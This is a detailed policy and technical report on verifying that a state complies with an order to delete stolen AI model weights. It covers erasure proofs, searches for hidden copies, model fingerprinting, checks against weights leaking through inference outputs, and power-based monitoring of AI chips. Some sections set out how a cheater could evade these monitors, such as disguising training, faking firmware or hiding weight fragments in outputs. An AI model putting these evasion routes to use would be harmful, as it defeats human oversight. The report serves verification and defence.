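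*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases these powers on self-defence under the UN Charter. A pre-emptive strike on a data centre would be very hard to justify on that basis, particularly in a state that never joined the agreement, because a treaty cannot remove a non-member's protection against force. MIRI argues that states would act anyway if they believed superintelligence was imminent, so stating the limits is safer than leaving them implicit. That argument does not extend to an ordinary stolen model.

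The draft's rules on withdrawal are more useful for State A. A departing state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and must remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Such a rule could have countered North Korea's tactic of leaving to escape pressure, if anyone had been able to enforce it. But hardware controls work better against training a model than against running one. The draft covers clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, while the distilled model in the example needs only one accelerator to run.

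### A graduated clause for the example

Suppose State A and State B are among the 32 parties to a treaty on model weights. Members receive new AI chips under annual quotas, use shared models and vote in the treaty's council. The shared models should run on servers that the member using them doesn't control, because a member that received the weights could keep using them after its access was suspended.

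The deadlines in the clause follow the earlier sample order. If the firm used all the time allowed, it would list its files by day 14, delete them by day 58 and delete its backups by day 134.

1. If the tribunal finds a material breach and orders deletion, the responsible state loses the benefits below without any vote. Days run from the order, and any delay by the verifier extends the deadlines.

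| Trigger | Benefit suspended | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| The tribunal issues its order | Votes on compliance, and the right to stand for the council | Two inspections in the year after full deletion find no covered files |
| No complete list of files by day 14 | Access to shared models | The verifier confirms full deletion, including backups |
| Listed files not deleted by day 58 | Half of new chip deliveries | The verifier confirms deletion of everything except backups |
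| Backups or other listed files remain after day 134 | The other half of new chip deliveries, and all other votes | The verifier confirms full deletion, including backups |

2. The verifier confirms deletion when it has completed every check in Annex 2 and found no covered file. It does not have to certify that no copy exists anywhere.
3. Each benefit returns 14 days after its condition is met, unless two-thirds of the parties voting find the verifier's report unsound. The same majority may return a benefit early to reward cooperation. The injured and responsible states have no vote on either question.
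4. If the verifier later finds a covered file that the holder concealed, all these benefits stop again at once.
5. No suspension affects the ban on unlawful derivatives, the deletion order, the verifier's access, or chips for hospitals.
6. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice, but must still carry out any deletion order and admit the verifier for breaches committed before it left.
7. No party may use Article 60 or countermeasures in response to the same breach until the last step in the table has been in force for 180 days.

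State B first regains the benefits it values most, which gives it a reason to delete promptly. It regains its votes on compliance last because withholding them does little economic harm during the longer search for hidden copies. Paragraph 2 matters because no verifier could honestly certify that every copy is gone, and State B would have no reason to try to meet an impossible condition.

The chip suspension would not stop the firm from running the derivatives on the 10,000 accelerators it already has. With a quota of 40,000 accelerators a year, State B would lose about 4,200 between day 58 and day 134, and about 3,300 a month after that. Most of this loss would fall on companies that had nothing to do with the breach, giving them good reason to press their government to enforce the order.

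## Proving that declared copies were wiped

Under the treaty clause, State B regains most of its benefits only when the verifier confirms deletion. The firm's sworn certificate is not enough, so the verifier needs evidence from the machines themselves. For declared copies, the verifier knows from the firm's list which machines to test, but it has to search for copies on unlisted machines.

Engineers designed most erasure methods for owners who want their data gone, but the firm may want to keep its data. The verifier therefore has to consider how the firm could fake each method.

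### Four ways to erase a drive

Deleting a file in the ordinary way usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is. The weights stay on the drive until other data overwrites them. The standard American guidance on more thorough methods is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version, Revision 2, dates from September 2025, and its July draft (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) explains the main methods.

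Overwriting replaces the old contents with new data, such as zeros. Even a laboratory usually struggles to recover data after that, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the old practice of making up to 39 passes. Overwriting can miss data on flash drives, which spread data across their cells to reduce wear and keep spare cells that the computer cannot reach. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical capacity but offers the user only 900 GB, and the other 124 GB could hold the entire distilled model. A verifier who relies on overwriting has to trust the drive's firmware, its built-in software, to report the true capacity and to write to the locations the computer specifies.

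Many drives also have a built-in purge command that erases the spare cells, but the verifier then has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly. A skilled firm could also install altered firmware that reports success without erasing anything. According to NIST, Revision 2 covers how to establish trust in a vendor's implementation, but leaves most technical details to other standards, such as IEEE 2883.

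Cryptographic erasure destroys the key to data that a drive holds only in encrypted form, which leaves the data in place but makes it unreadable. It takes seconds, and Chandramouli and Hibbard note that it may be the only option for cloud storage, where customers have no access to the physical drives. It fails if another copy of the key survives, or if the firm saved the weights somewhere before turning on encryption.

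Cryptographic erasure is the weakest of the four methods against a dishonest firm. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so an employee could write it on a slip of paper as 64 characters. The firm would then have to hide only the slip, not 1 TB of weights. The verifier should have the key destroyed as a quick first step and then have the encrypted data overwritten. It could skip the overwriting if the only key had always been inside a tamper-resistant chip under the verifier's control, but the firm is unlikely to have stored stolen weights that way.

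Physical destruction requires the least trust in software. The draft lists melting, burning and disintegration among the techniques. It warns against shredding or pulverising drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because some destructive techniques become less effective as drives store data more densely. The main risk is that the firm hands over the wrong drive. The verifier can guard against this by checking the serial number and, just before the drive is destroyed, comparing the files' hashes with those from its earlier examination.

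Accelerator memory needs none of these methods because it loses its contents when the power is off. The firm could reload the weights from a drive within minutes, though, so the verifier should deal with the drives before it allows the accelerators to restart.

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation knows where its information is, so one forgotten backup tape can defeat all four methods. For the drives the firm has declared, the verifier can at least avoid relying on the firm's computers by removing each drive, connecting it to the verifier's own machine, checking the firmware and doing the erasing itself.

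### Filling the memory with random data

A proof of secure erasure is a protocol for proving that a device has overwritten its memory, even if its software can't be trusted. It relies on the device's limited capacity. A device with room for 100 GB cannot store 100 GB of new random data and also keep 1 GB of old weights. Compression doesn't help, because random data has no patterns to exploit.

The basic protocol has four steps:

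1. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's whole memory.
2. The device stores the data, which overwrites whatever was there.
3. The verifier picks blocks at random and asks the device for their contents.
4. The verifier checks that each answer is correct and arrived in time.

Suppose the device secretly keeps a fraction *f* of its memory for old data. It then lacks the same fraction of the random data, so each query has a probability *f* of asking for a missing block. The device passes all *r* queries with probability (1 − *f*)^*r*, so the verifier catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*r*. If the device keeps 1% of its memory, the verifier catches it about 63% of the time with 100 queries and about 95% of the time with 300.

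Perito and Tsudik's 2010 paper, *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, introduced proofs of secure erasure for small wireless sensors that might contain malware. In the simplest version, the sensor sends back all the random data it received. In another, it sends back only a short keyed digest of the data, using the last few bits as the key. The sensor can't start calculating the digest until those bits arrive, and by then it must have stored everything else. With an ordinary hash, a cheating sensor could calculate the reply as the data arrived and discard the data.

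On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and calculating the fastest digest took another 28. The verifier can save time by checking only some blocks. In Perito and Tsudik's example, malware occupies 51 of a device's 5,120 blocks, and the verifier checks 512. Their formula gives about a 99.4% chance of detection, although the paper prints 99.94%.

The protocol assumes that nobody has altered the hardware. If the firm has secretly added a memory chip, it can store the random data there and leave the weights where they were. The verifier would therefore have to open the machines and compare their parts with the manufacturer's specifications.

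### Help from another computer

Perito and Tsudik also assumed that the device communicates only with the verifier during the test. Otherwise a cheating device can forward the random data to a second computer, leave its own memory unchanged, and retrieve each answer from it. State B's firm would only need to forward the part it had no room for, which is 1 TB if it is hiding the fine-tuned copy.

For wireless sensors, Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming all other radio signals. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objected that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some frequencies. He also proved, in a formal model of an attacker who controls the network, that no protocol can guarantee erasure without some limit on how close the attacker can be to the verifier.

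*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) uses response times to enforce such a limit. The verifier fills the memory as before, then asks for one random block at a time and sets a deadline for each answer. A signal travels at most 300 metres in a microsecond. If the deadline is one microsecond, a helper more than 150 metres away cannot receive the question and return the answer in time, even with an infinitely fast computer.

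Bursuc and colleagues allow the helper unlimited memory and computing power. The helper can see all the random data and rearrange the device's memory between questions, but it cannot act between a question and its answer. They prove that the device still has to store nearly all the random data to have a good chance of passing. The verifier also needs an independent way to know which device is answering, such as looking at it.

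### Replacing the transfer with a seed

Sending enough data to fill the device's memory is slow. It would be much quicker to send a short random number, called a seed, and have the device expand it to fill the memory. But with an ordinary expansion method, a cheating device could discard most of the data and recalculate any block when the verifier asked for it.

Bursuc and colleagues prevent this by making recalculation slow. The device works through a large network of points, or graph, in a fixed order. At each point it calculates a label by hashing the point's name together with the labels of the points leading to it. The seed determines the hash function, so the device cannot prepare the labels in advance. It stores the labels of *m* chosen points, which fill its memory.

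If the device discards some of these labels, it can recover them only through a long chain of hash calculations. Extra processors don't help, because each calculation needs the result of the one before. The verifier sets a deadline too short for the device to finish the chain. The graph needs many such chains, so that a random question is likely to require one. Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph in which a cheater that keeps *k* fewer than *m* labels must work through a long chain to recover at least *k* of the labels it was meant to store, whichever ones it keeps. The device can also calculate the labels with very little working memory, which matters because a cheater could hide data in any spare space.

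In their example, a device with 100 KB of memory retains 6 KB of malware. The verifier must ask 112 questions to reduce the device's chance of passing to one in 1,000, since 0.94^112 ≈ 0.001. This figure applies to a device that never guesses an answer, and the proof treats the hash function as perfectly random. Both simplifications are common in cryptography.

### Tests on small devices

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran the first experimental comparison of these protocols in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*. They tested seven protocols and six hash function implementations on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, the simple chips used in household gadgets. A laptop about a metre away verified the erasure over Bluetooth. The devices erased between 2 and 8 KB. The protocols from Bursuc's team used 71 timed questions, enough to verify that 90% of the memory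 had been erased, with a one-in-1,000 chance of error.

The table gives total times with the fastest hash function for each device. It includes two older seed-based protocols. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published one in 2011, and Karvelas and Kiayias published the other in 2014.

| Protocol | What the verifier sends first | Resists a distant helper | 8 KB on the CC2652 chip | 2 KB on the F5529 chip |
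|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Random data | No | 23.2 s | 2.9 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | Random data | Yes | 29.7 s | 6.8 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, main graph | Seed | Yes | 8.7 s | 31.1 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter graph | Seed | Yes | 7.2 s | 18.3 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | Seed | No | 1.9 s | 10.0 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Seed | No | 1.3 s | 16.7 s |

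No protocol was best on every device. Sending seeds worked better on the CC2652, which calculates quickly but had a slow connection, while sending the random data was quicker on the F5529 because it calculates slowly. Karvelas and Kiayias's protocol was the fastest on the CC2652, but it guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

Results from devices with a few kilobytes of memory may not hold for larger ones. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs's protocol performed well at that size, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the memory, so moving from 8 KB to 8 GB would multiply it by about a trillion.

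### How many queries the firm's storage needs

State B's firm has 100 PB of storage, about 12 trillion times as much as the largest memory in the experiment. If it hides the 1 TB fine-tuned copy there, *f* is 0.00001. The verifier needs about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of catching it, since 1 − 0.99999^300,000 ≈ 0.95. Smaller files require more queries:

| What the firm hides | Where | Fraction hidden | Queries for 95% detection |
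|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy, 1 TB | 100 PB of storage | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| The same copy compressed to four bits per weight, 0.5 TB | 100 PB of storage | 1 in 200,000 | About 600,000 |
| Distilled model, 0.1 TB | 100 PB of storage | 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| Part of a model, 1 GB | One 192 GB accelerator | 1 in 192 | 574 |

Even 3 million queries are manageable. At one millisecond each, they would take 50 minutes if run one after another, and the verifier can query many drives at once.

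The simple formula assumes that the firm discards whole blocks of random data. A cheating firm might instead keep most of every block and guess the rest. Bursuc and colleagues' proof for the random-data protocol covers such tricks, but its stronger guarantee applies only if the blocks are large enough. For 1 TB hidden in 100 PB, each block must be at least about 12.5 KB. With 1 MB blocks, the number of queries needed rises only from 300,000 to about 303,000.

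Filling the storage takes much longer than querying it. Sending 100 PB over a 100 GB per second link takes about 11.6 days. If the firm's 10,000 accelerators sat idle during the transfer, the lost time would cost about $8.3 million at the $3 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier. Ten such links would cut the transfer to 28 hours, if the drives could write that fast.

The verifier can generate the 100 PB of data from a secret seed and recalculate any block when it needs to check an answer, so it doesn't have to store its own copy. The firm must not learn the seed, or it could also recalculate blocks instead of storing them.

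A public seed and a graph would avoid the need to send random data, but would not necessarily save time. The number of points in Bursuc and colleagues' graph grows roughly as *m*(log₂ *m*)², where *m* is the number of blocks to be filled. A 192 GB accelerator holds 6 billion 32-byte blocks, which implies more than 6 trillion hash calculations. These would take nearly two hours at an assumed 1 billion a second, while sending 192 GB of random data at 100 GB per second takes about two seconds.

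### Running the test in a data centre

The firm's storage also contains lawful models and customers' records, which the verifier has no right to destroy. If those files stay in place, the firm could compress them and hide copies of the fine-tuned model in the freed space. Shrinking 50 PB of files by 1% would free 500 TB, enough for 500 copies.

Perito and Tsudik's method for installing new software offers a way around this. The verifier encrypts the lawful files with a key that the firm doesn't have, and uses the encrypted files as part of the fill. Without the key, the encrypted files are as hard to compress as random data. After the test, the verifier hands over the key and the firm recovers its files. The verifier would have to inspect the files first, in case the firm had disguised the weights as a customer database, and that inspection could raise privacy problems.

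The verifier also has to test all the storage at once, or disconnect each rack as soon as it passes. Otherwise the firm could move the weights from an untested rack to one that has already passed.

Response times are less useful in a data centre than for a small device. A flash drive takes roughly 80 microseconds to return a random block, long enough for light to travel about 16 km through optical fibre. Another machine with faster memory could easily supply the block in time from the next rack, and could still meet the deadline from several kilometres away.

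A rack is easier to isolate than a wireless sensor because the verifier can unplug the network cables. The verifier should also look for hidden connections, because the firm could use a concealed link carrying 1 billion bits a second to send 1 TB of random data to a helper in a little over two hours, well within an 11-day test. Once the verifier has unplugged the cables and inspected the hardware, Perito and Tsudik's isolation assumption becomes fairly realistic, and the verifier can use simple random data without strict deadlines.

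### Testing accelerator memory

An AI accelerator, most commonly a GPU, usually sits in a server with its own ordinary memory. A correct answer doesn't prove that the accelerator stored the data, because the server may have stored it instead. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, measured whether timing can show which of the two stored the data.

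Monfared and colleagues placed 60 GB of random data on an Nvidia H100. At unpredictable moments, the verifier sent a new random number, which the H100 had to combine with the stored data in a calculation that accessed scattered parts of its memory. They ran the test 550 times. When the data was in the server's memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, which was easy to detect. Running the large language model Qwen2.5-72B was also detectable, because it pushed part of the random data off the H100 and slowed the answers.

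The experiment is encouraging because it used a real AI chip and a large amount of memory. But Monfared and colleagues aimed to detect unauthorised use of a chip, not to prove erasure, and they say their measurements are not cryptographic proof. They did not set formal thresholds for passing or estimate how often the test would wrongly flag an honest user or miss a dishonest one. Their hardware check identifies the model of GPU but not the individual device, so an identical GPU elsewhere could respond in its place.

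The 60 GB of random data also left about 20 GB free on an 80 GB H100, so five such chips could together hold the 0.1 TB distilled model. A deletion test would have to fill almost all of each chip's memory and also cover the server's memory and drives, since the firm could move the weights there during the test.

### Relying on trusted hardware

Some chips support remote attestation, which means they can sign a report of the software they are running with a key built in by the manufacturer. The verifier could have the firm's machines run an approved erasure program and send a signed report when it finished. This would take far fewer resources than filling 100 PB with random data, and inspectors would not need to visit.

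Wiping is hard to prove because the firm owns the chips. *Remote Attestation*, a literature review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), found that attestation protocols generally disregard attackers with physical access because defending against them is usually infeasible. The firm has years of such access, and perhaps help from State B's intelligence services. Monfared and colleagues list repeated attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and report that researchers have broken the confidential-computing mode of Nvidia's chips at low cost. Nvidia does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks.

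Even a sound report may go out of date quickly. Banks and colleagues describe attacks in which a device presents the correct software during the check and runs something else afterwards. A fresh random number in each request stops the device from replaying an old report, but not from loading new files a minute later. Signed reports are therefore best for routine monitoring between inspections. They would catch a careless firm, and a dishonest one would have to attack its own hardware to evade them.

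### Copies made before the test

No test of the declared machines can show whether the firm copied the weights to an unlisted drive before erasing them, however many queries the verifier makes. Copying ordinary digital data leaves the original unchanged, so the erased machines contain the same random data and give the same answers at the same speed whether or not the firm kept a copy.

Access logs might reveal the copying, but the firm controls them, so evidence about the copy has to come from elsewhere, such as the unlisted drive or an employee who knows about it.

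Quantum physics offers a partial exception, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. In 2020 the cryptographers Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this fact to design encryption with certified deletion. The sender encodes an encrypted message in particles of light. Some particles carry the message and others are checks, but the recipient doesn't know which are which. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle as if it were a check. This destroys the message, and the results serve as a certificate. If they match the sender's records, the recipient can no longer read the message, even if it later obtains the decryption key.

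Certified deletion cannot help with the firm's existing models. The firm already has the weights as ordinary data and could copy them before anyone converted them into quantum states. The guarantee also ends once a recipient decrypts the message, because the result is ordinary data.

In a future arrangement, for example, State A might leave an encrypted backup of its model with a custodian in State B and send the short decryption key under certified deletion. The terabyte-sized backup could stay on normal drives. If State A later ended the arrangement, a valid certificate would show that the custodian had never read the key and no longer could. But the custodian would have to preserve fragile quantum states until then, which is still very difficult over long periods.

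## Looking for undeclared copies and rebuilt models

A verifier who wipes every drive on the firm's list may still not know whether the list was complete. The firm might have left out a copy on purpose or forgotten one. Facebook, a British privacy regulator and the world's chemical weapons inspectors have all accepted declarations that later proved wrong.

### Three false assurances

In December 2015 the Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica held data on Facebook users, which an academic named Aleksandr Kogan had collected through a personality quiz. Facebook asked those involved to certify that they had destroyed the data. Kogan did so in June 2016, and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed for its affiliate SCL in April 2017. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, signed a similar form and later said Facebook had done nothing to check it. Wylie went to journalists,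 and in March 2018 the New York Times reported that it had seen some of the raw data. Cambridge Analytica still insisted that it had deleted everything, but it had already used the data to build the algorithms that the Federal Trade Commission later ordered it to destroy.

Google's failure looks more like carelessness. In 2010 the company admitted that the cars photographing roads for its Street View service had also recorded data sent over unprotected Wi-Fi networks. It promised the British privacy regulator that it would delete the British data, and said in December 2010 that it had. In July 2012 Google told the regulator that it still had some, which its staff had found while physically inspecting and rescanning thousands of Street View disks. A year later the regulator gave Google 35 days to destroy what remained.

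Syria's case is the most relevant because inspectors verified the destruction of what Syria had declared. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of the declared chemicals shipped abroad in 2014. But Bashar al-Assad's government had left weapons off its 2013 declaration. For 12 years, inspectors found gaps and contradictions but could not prove what was missing.

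The inspectors made progress only after Assad's fall in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the inspectors had information about more than 100 others. They began visiting in March 2025, and by late May 2026 they had been to more than 20 locations, questioned former weapons experts and found traces of chemical agents in buried barrels. That month they also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* puts their number at more than 70 and calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud.

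The new government's help was decisive. According to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Syria told the UN Security Council that it had arranged 32 inspection visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September. In *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, an article for the Syrian state news agency, Ibrahim (2026) reports that the head of the OPCW praised the work in late November. The search is far from over, though, and one person quoted in Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* doubts that a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible.

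### Searching in the right order

The verifier should begin by freezing the evidence at the firm, which means suspending automatic deletion, stopping staff from taking drives out of the building, and copying the logs to a machine that the verifier controls. Evidence can disappear even when a government is cooperating. Syria reported a site near Aleppo to the inspectors, but 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from it, and the Syrian army had to open an investigation.

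The verifier then records a hash of each known file. It should also hash each file in small blocks, so that the unchanged parts of an altered copy can still match. Searching all the firm's storage for these hashes will find forgotten backups and renamed files, but not encrypted copies or files in which every block has changed, such as compressed versions.

The verifier then compares the files with the firm's records. If the training log shows that the firm saved 20 checkpoints but its list contains only 18, the firm has to account for the other two. Storage logs show who read or copied the weights, and network logs may show a large transfer. The drives in the building, plus those the firm can prove it scrapped, should match the purchase records. The firm could have edited its own logs, so the verifier should check them against records held by others, such as the internet provider's traffic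 totals and the drive supplier's invoices.

Google's experience suggests that a physical count is worthwhile, though tedious. If the firm being inspected keeps its 100 PB of storage on 20 TB drives, it has 5,000 drives, and two or three people could check every serial number in a few days. They would still miss a drive that an employee had bought privately.

Interviews work best after the verifier has read the logs. The verifier should interview people separately, starting with those who ran backups and moved equipment, and ask how they normally did the work. An engineer might mention a weekly copy to another office, which gives the verifier a place to look even if nobody meant to hide anything.

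Staff also need a safe way to come forward on their own initiative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, notes that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden copy has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year. With ten such people, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With two, it is about 10%. State A can't rely on this method, because one person can copy 1 TB without help, but it is inexpensive. The tribunal should require State B to protect whistleblowers from dismissal and prosecution, let them contact the verifier directly, and perhaps offer them a reward and a home abroad.

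The verifier should use what it has learned to choose which sites to inspect, such as the firm's other offices, its contractors' data centres and the storage company that holds its old tapes. Short notice matters more at these sites than at the main data centre, because someone can carry a drive out of an office in a minute.

### Why 1 TB is easy to hide

Model weights can be stored on a memory card, and shops sell 1 TB cards about the size of a fingernail. A card in a drawer uses no electricity, gives off no radiation and leaves no chemical traces in the soil. Encrypted weights look like random data, so an inspector who finds the card may not be able to tell what is on it. The owner can split the file among several cards or keep it in another country.

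Finding an undeclared copy would settle the matter, but no number of failed searches can prove that there isn't one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one takes a great deal of evidence. The report also says that it is extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data.

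One partial solution is to account for a scarce resource. If a country has a known number of AI chips and can explain how most of them are used, only the rest could be used to break the rules. This works fairly well for computing power but badly for storage, because memory cards are cheap and nobody keeps a register of them.

### Catching a copy in use

A hidden copy has little value to the firm until someone runs it or uses it to train another model, so the verifier can also look for signs of use.

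An obvious first step is to check the firm's later models for fingerprints, which are measurable traits that suggest which model they came from. If the verifier has access to a later model's weights, it can compare them with those it examined before deletion, since a fine-tuned or merged descendant usually still resembles its parent. Otherwise, it has to question the model and compare the answers. State A could have prepared for this by training its model to give unusual answers to a set of secret questions.

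Suppose there are 20 secret questions, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the expected answer to each. If the matches are independent, the chance of five or more is about one in 700,000. They may not be independent, because many models learn from the same web pages. The verifier should therefore try the questions on a range of unrelated models first.

A distilled model is harder to recognise, since it may never have seen the secret questions or their answers. State A could instead watermark its model's outputs by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that only it knows. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up a detectable trace of the watermark. Finding that trace in the firm's next model would be strong evidence of a breach, because the sample deletion order also forbids the firm to use the published version of its distilled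 model. It would not show that the firm had kept a secret copy, since in the example anyone can download the published version.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the firm might have used a hidden copy only internally, or trained the new model enough to weaken the fingerprint. A deletion order should therefore give the verifier access to the firm's internal models as well as its products.

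### Checking a model's answers

A different method could catch weights leaving a data centre. Someone who controls the server running a model could hide pieces of the weights in its answers to ordinary questions. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to limit this.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to choose one. If a trusted second server has the model and the random number, it can compute which token the first should have chosen. The two results will sometimes differ even without tampering, because different machines round numbers differently. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much difference to expect. Anyone hiding data in the choice of tokens has to stay within that margin or risk detection, which limits how much can leak.

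They tested the method on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. For the largest, a cheater could hide data in less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic. If a server sends out about 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while the introduction gives 0.01%, a difference that could mean many more false alarms on a busy service.

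State A should consider using this method on its own servers before the next theft. It would not have stopped someone from walking out with a drive. It also doesn't prevent distillation, because distillation trains a new model on the original's honest answers.

### Listening to the electricity

Several studies in 2026 tried to infer what an AI chip is doing from its electricity use or similar signals. They mostly focused on detecting training, which follows a different pattern over time from running a finished model.

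Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a classifier that had seen the other three. This caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

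The chip's own sensors are easier to use because they need no extra equipment. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of them once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised work. The method also needs hardware that prevents the owner from faking the readings, so it isn't yet suitable for monitoring a firm that wants to cheat.

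In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a chip was doing only what its owner had declared, which is closer to what a verifier needs to know. Kimpson's monitor learned the electrical pattern of the declared work and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

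If the owner secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the declared work, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and fail to flag it. Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recording and later test the monitor with work it should flag. The experiment used only one chip and a tiny model of 168 million parameters.

False alarms would be a problem in a firm as large as State B's. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rate held, one check of 10,000 accelerators doing permitted work would wrongly flag about 306 of them. At Kimpson's rate, the firm would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although that rate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm. An inspector could not investigate each one, so the verifier would have to look for groups of chips that raise alarms together.

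A meter on the whole building is simpler to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models such a meter and concludes that it could detect training in which many chips work in step, and that hiding such training would be expensive. Their *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that measuring the amount of hidden computing is much harder.

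The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The owner can do the declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the energy available for hidden work allows roughly

hidden share = declared share × (highest cost − lowest cost) / cost of hidden work

where the shares are fractions of the machine's capacity and the costs are per operation. If declared work takes up half the capacity and costs between 0.8 and 1.2 units per operation, and hidden work costs 0.5, the hidden share could reach 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 40%. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated a worst case of 116%, which means that a power meter alone might exclude nothing. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.) When the verifier could rerun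 the declared work and impose other strict conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

Even 5.9% of the firm's 10,000 accelerators is 590, and the fine-tuned copy needs six, so a power meter could not detect one running copy. The chip-level methods would struggle too, because they recognise a type of work, not a particular model. None of these studies tested whether a forbidden model answering questions looks different from a permitted one doing the same.

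Nor would any of these methods find a memory card in a drawer:

| Method | What it could reveal about use | What it reveals about an offline copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint test | A later model descends from a forbidden one | Nothing until the firm makes a model from it |
| Checks on a model's answers | Weights are leaving through the answers | Nothing, though earlier checks might have caught the leak |
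| Current probe or chip sensors | Undeclared training on a monitored chip | Nothing until someone uses it on such a chip |
| Building's power meter | A large training run | Nothing until someone uses it for a large run there |

### What three reports say about hidden facilities

The firm, or State B itself, might run a hidden copy in a building that no inspector knows about. Three reports on verifying AI agreements consider such facilities, and all focus on chips because chips, unlike weights, are scarce.

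| Report | How to deal with undeclared facilities | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues (Oxford) | Satellite images, intelligence and accounting for known chips | Rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today, but should be after about five years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues (RAND) | A separate check for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips | Whistleblowing and interviews need little preparation; hardware methods need substantial research |
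| Scher and Thiergart (MIRI) | Tracking chips from the factory onwards | Inspections could start almost at once; most other methods need years |

Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024, reissued by MIRI in June 2025) are the most doubtful about looking for secret data centres. They expect developers to get better at spreading one training run across many small sites, and they think the few companies that make advanced chips are easier to watch. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about new equipment, estimating that monitoring devices placed outside the chips, for example on network cables, might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. Baker and colleagues warn that owners could probably get around such devices until researchers have solved a long list of problems.

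The reports are less useful for a single stolen model. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that uses thousands of chips for months, whereas the distilled model runs on one chip. Scher and Thiergart come closest to the firm's case. They suggest keeping weights inside a few heavily secured data centres and monitoring those, which is good advice for State A's next model but too late for this one. For now, State A's verifier would have to rely mostly on inspections, records and people.

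### How much a clean search should reassure State A

Suppose State A thinks there is a 30% chance that the firm has hidden a copy, and that a search would find a hidden copy 60% of the time. Imagine 1,000 such cases. In 700 the firm has no hidden copy, and the search finds nothing. In 300 it has one, and the search finds 180 and misses 120. That leaves 820 clean searches, of which 120 are wrong:

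120 / 820 ≈ 15%

One clean search has roughly halved the probability State A assigns to a hidden copy. If a second search also finds 60% of hidden copies, regardless of the first search's result, it will miss 48 of the remaining 120. A second clean result would lower the probability to 48/748, or about 6%. State A would need five clean searches in total to get below 1%.

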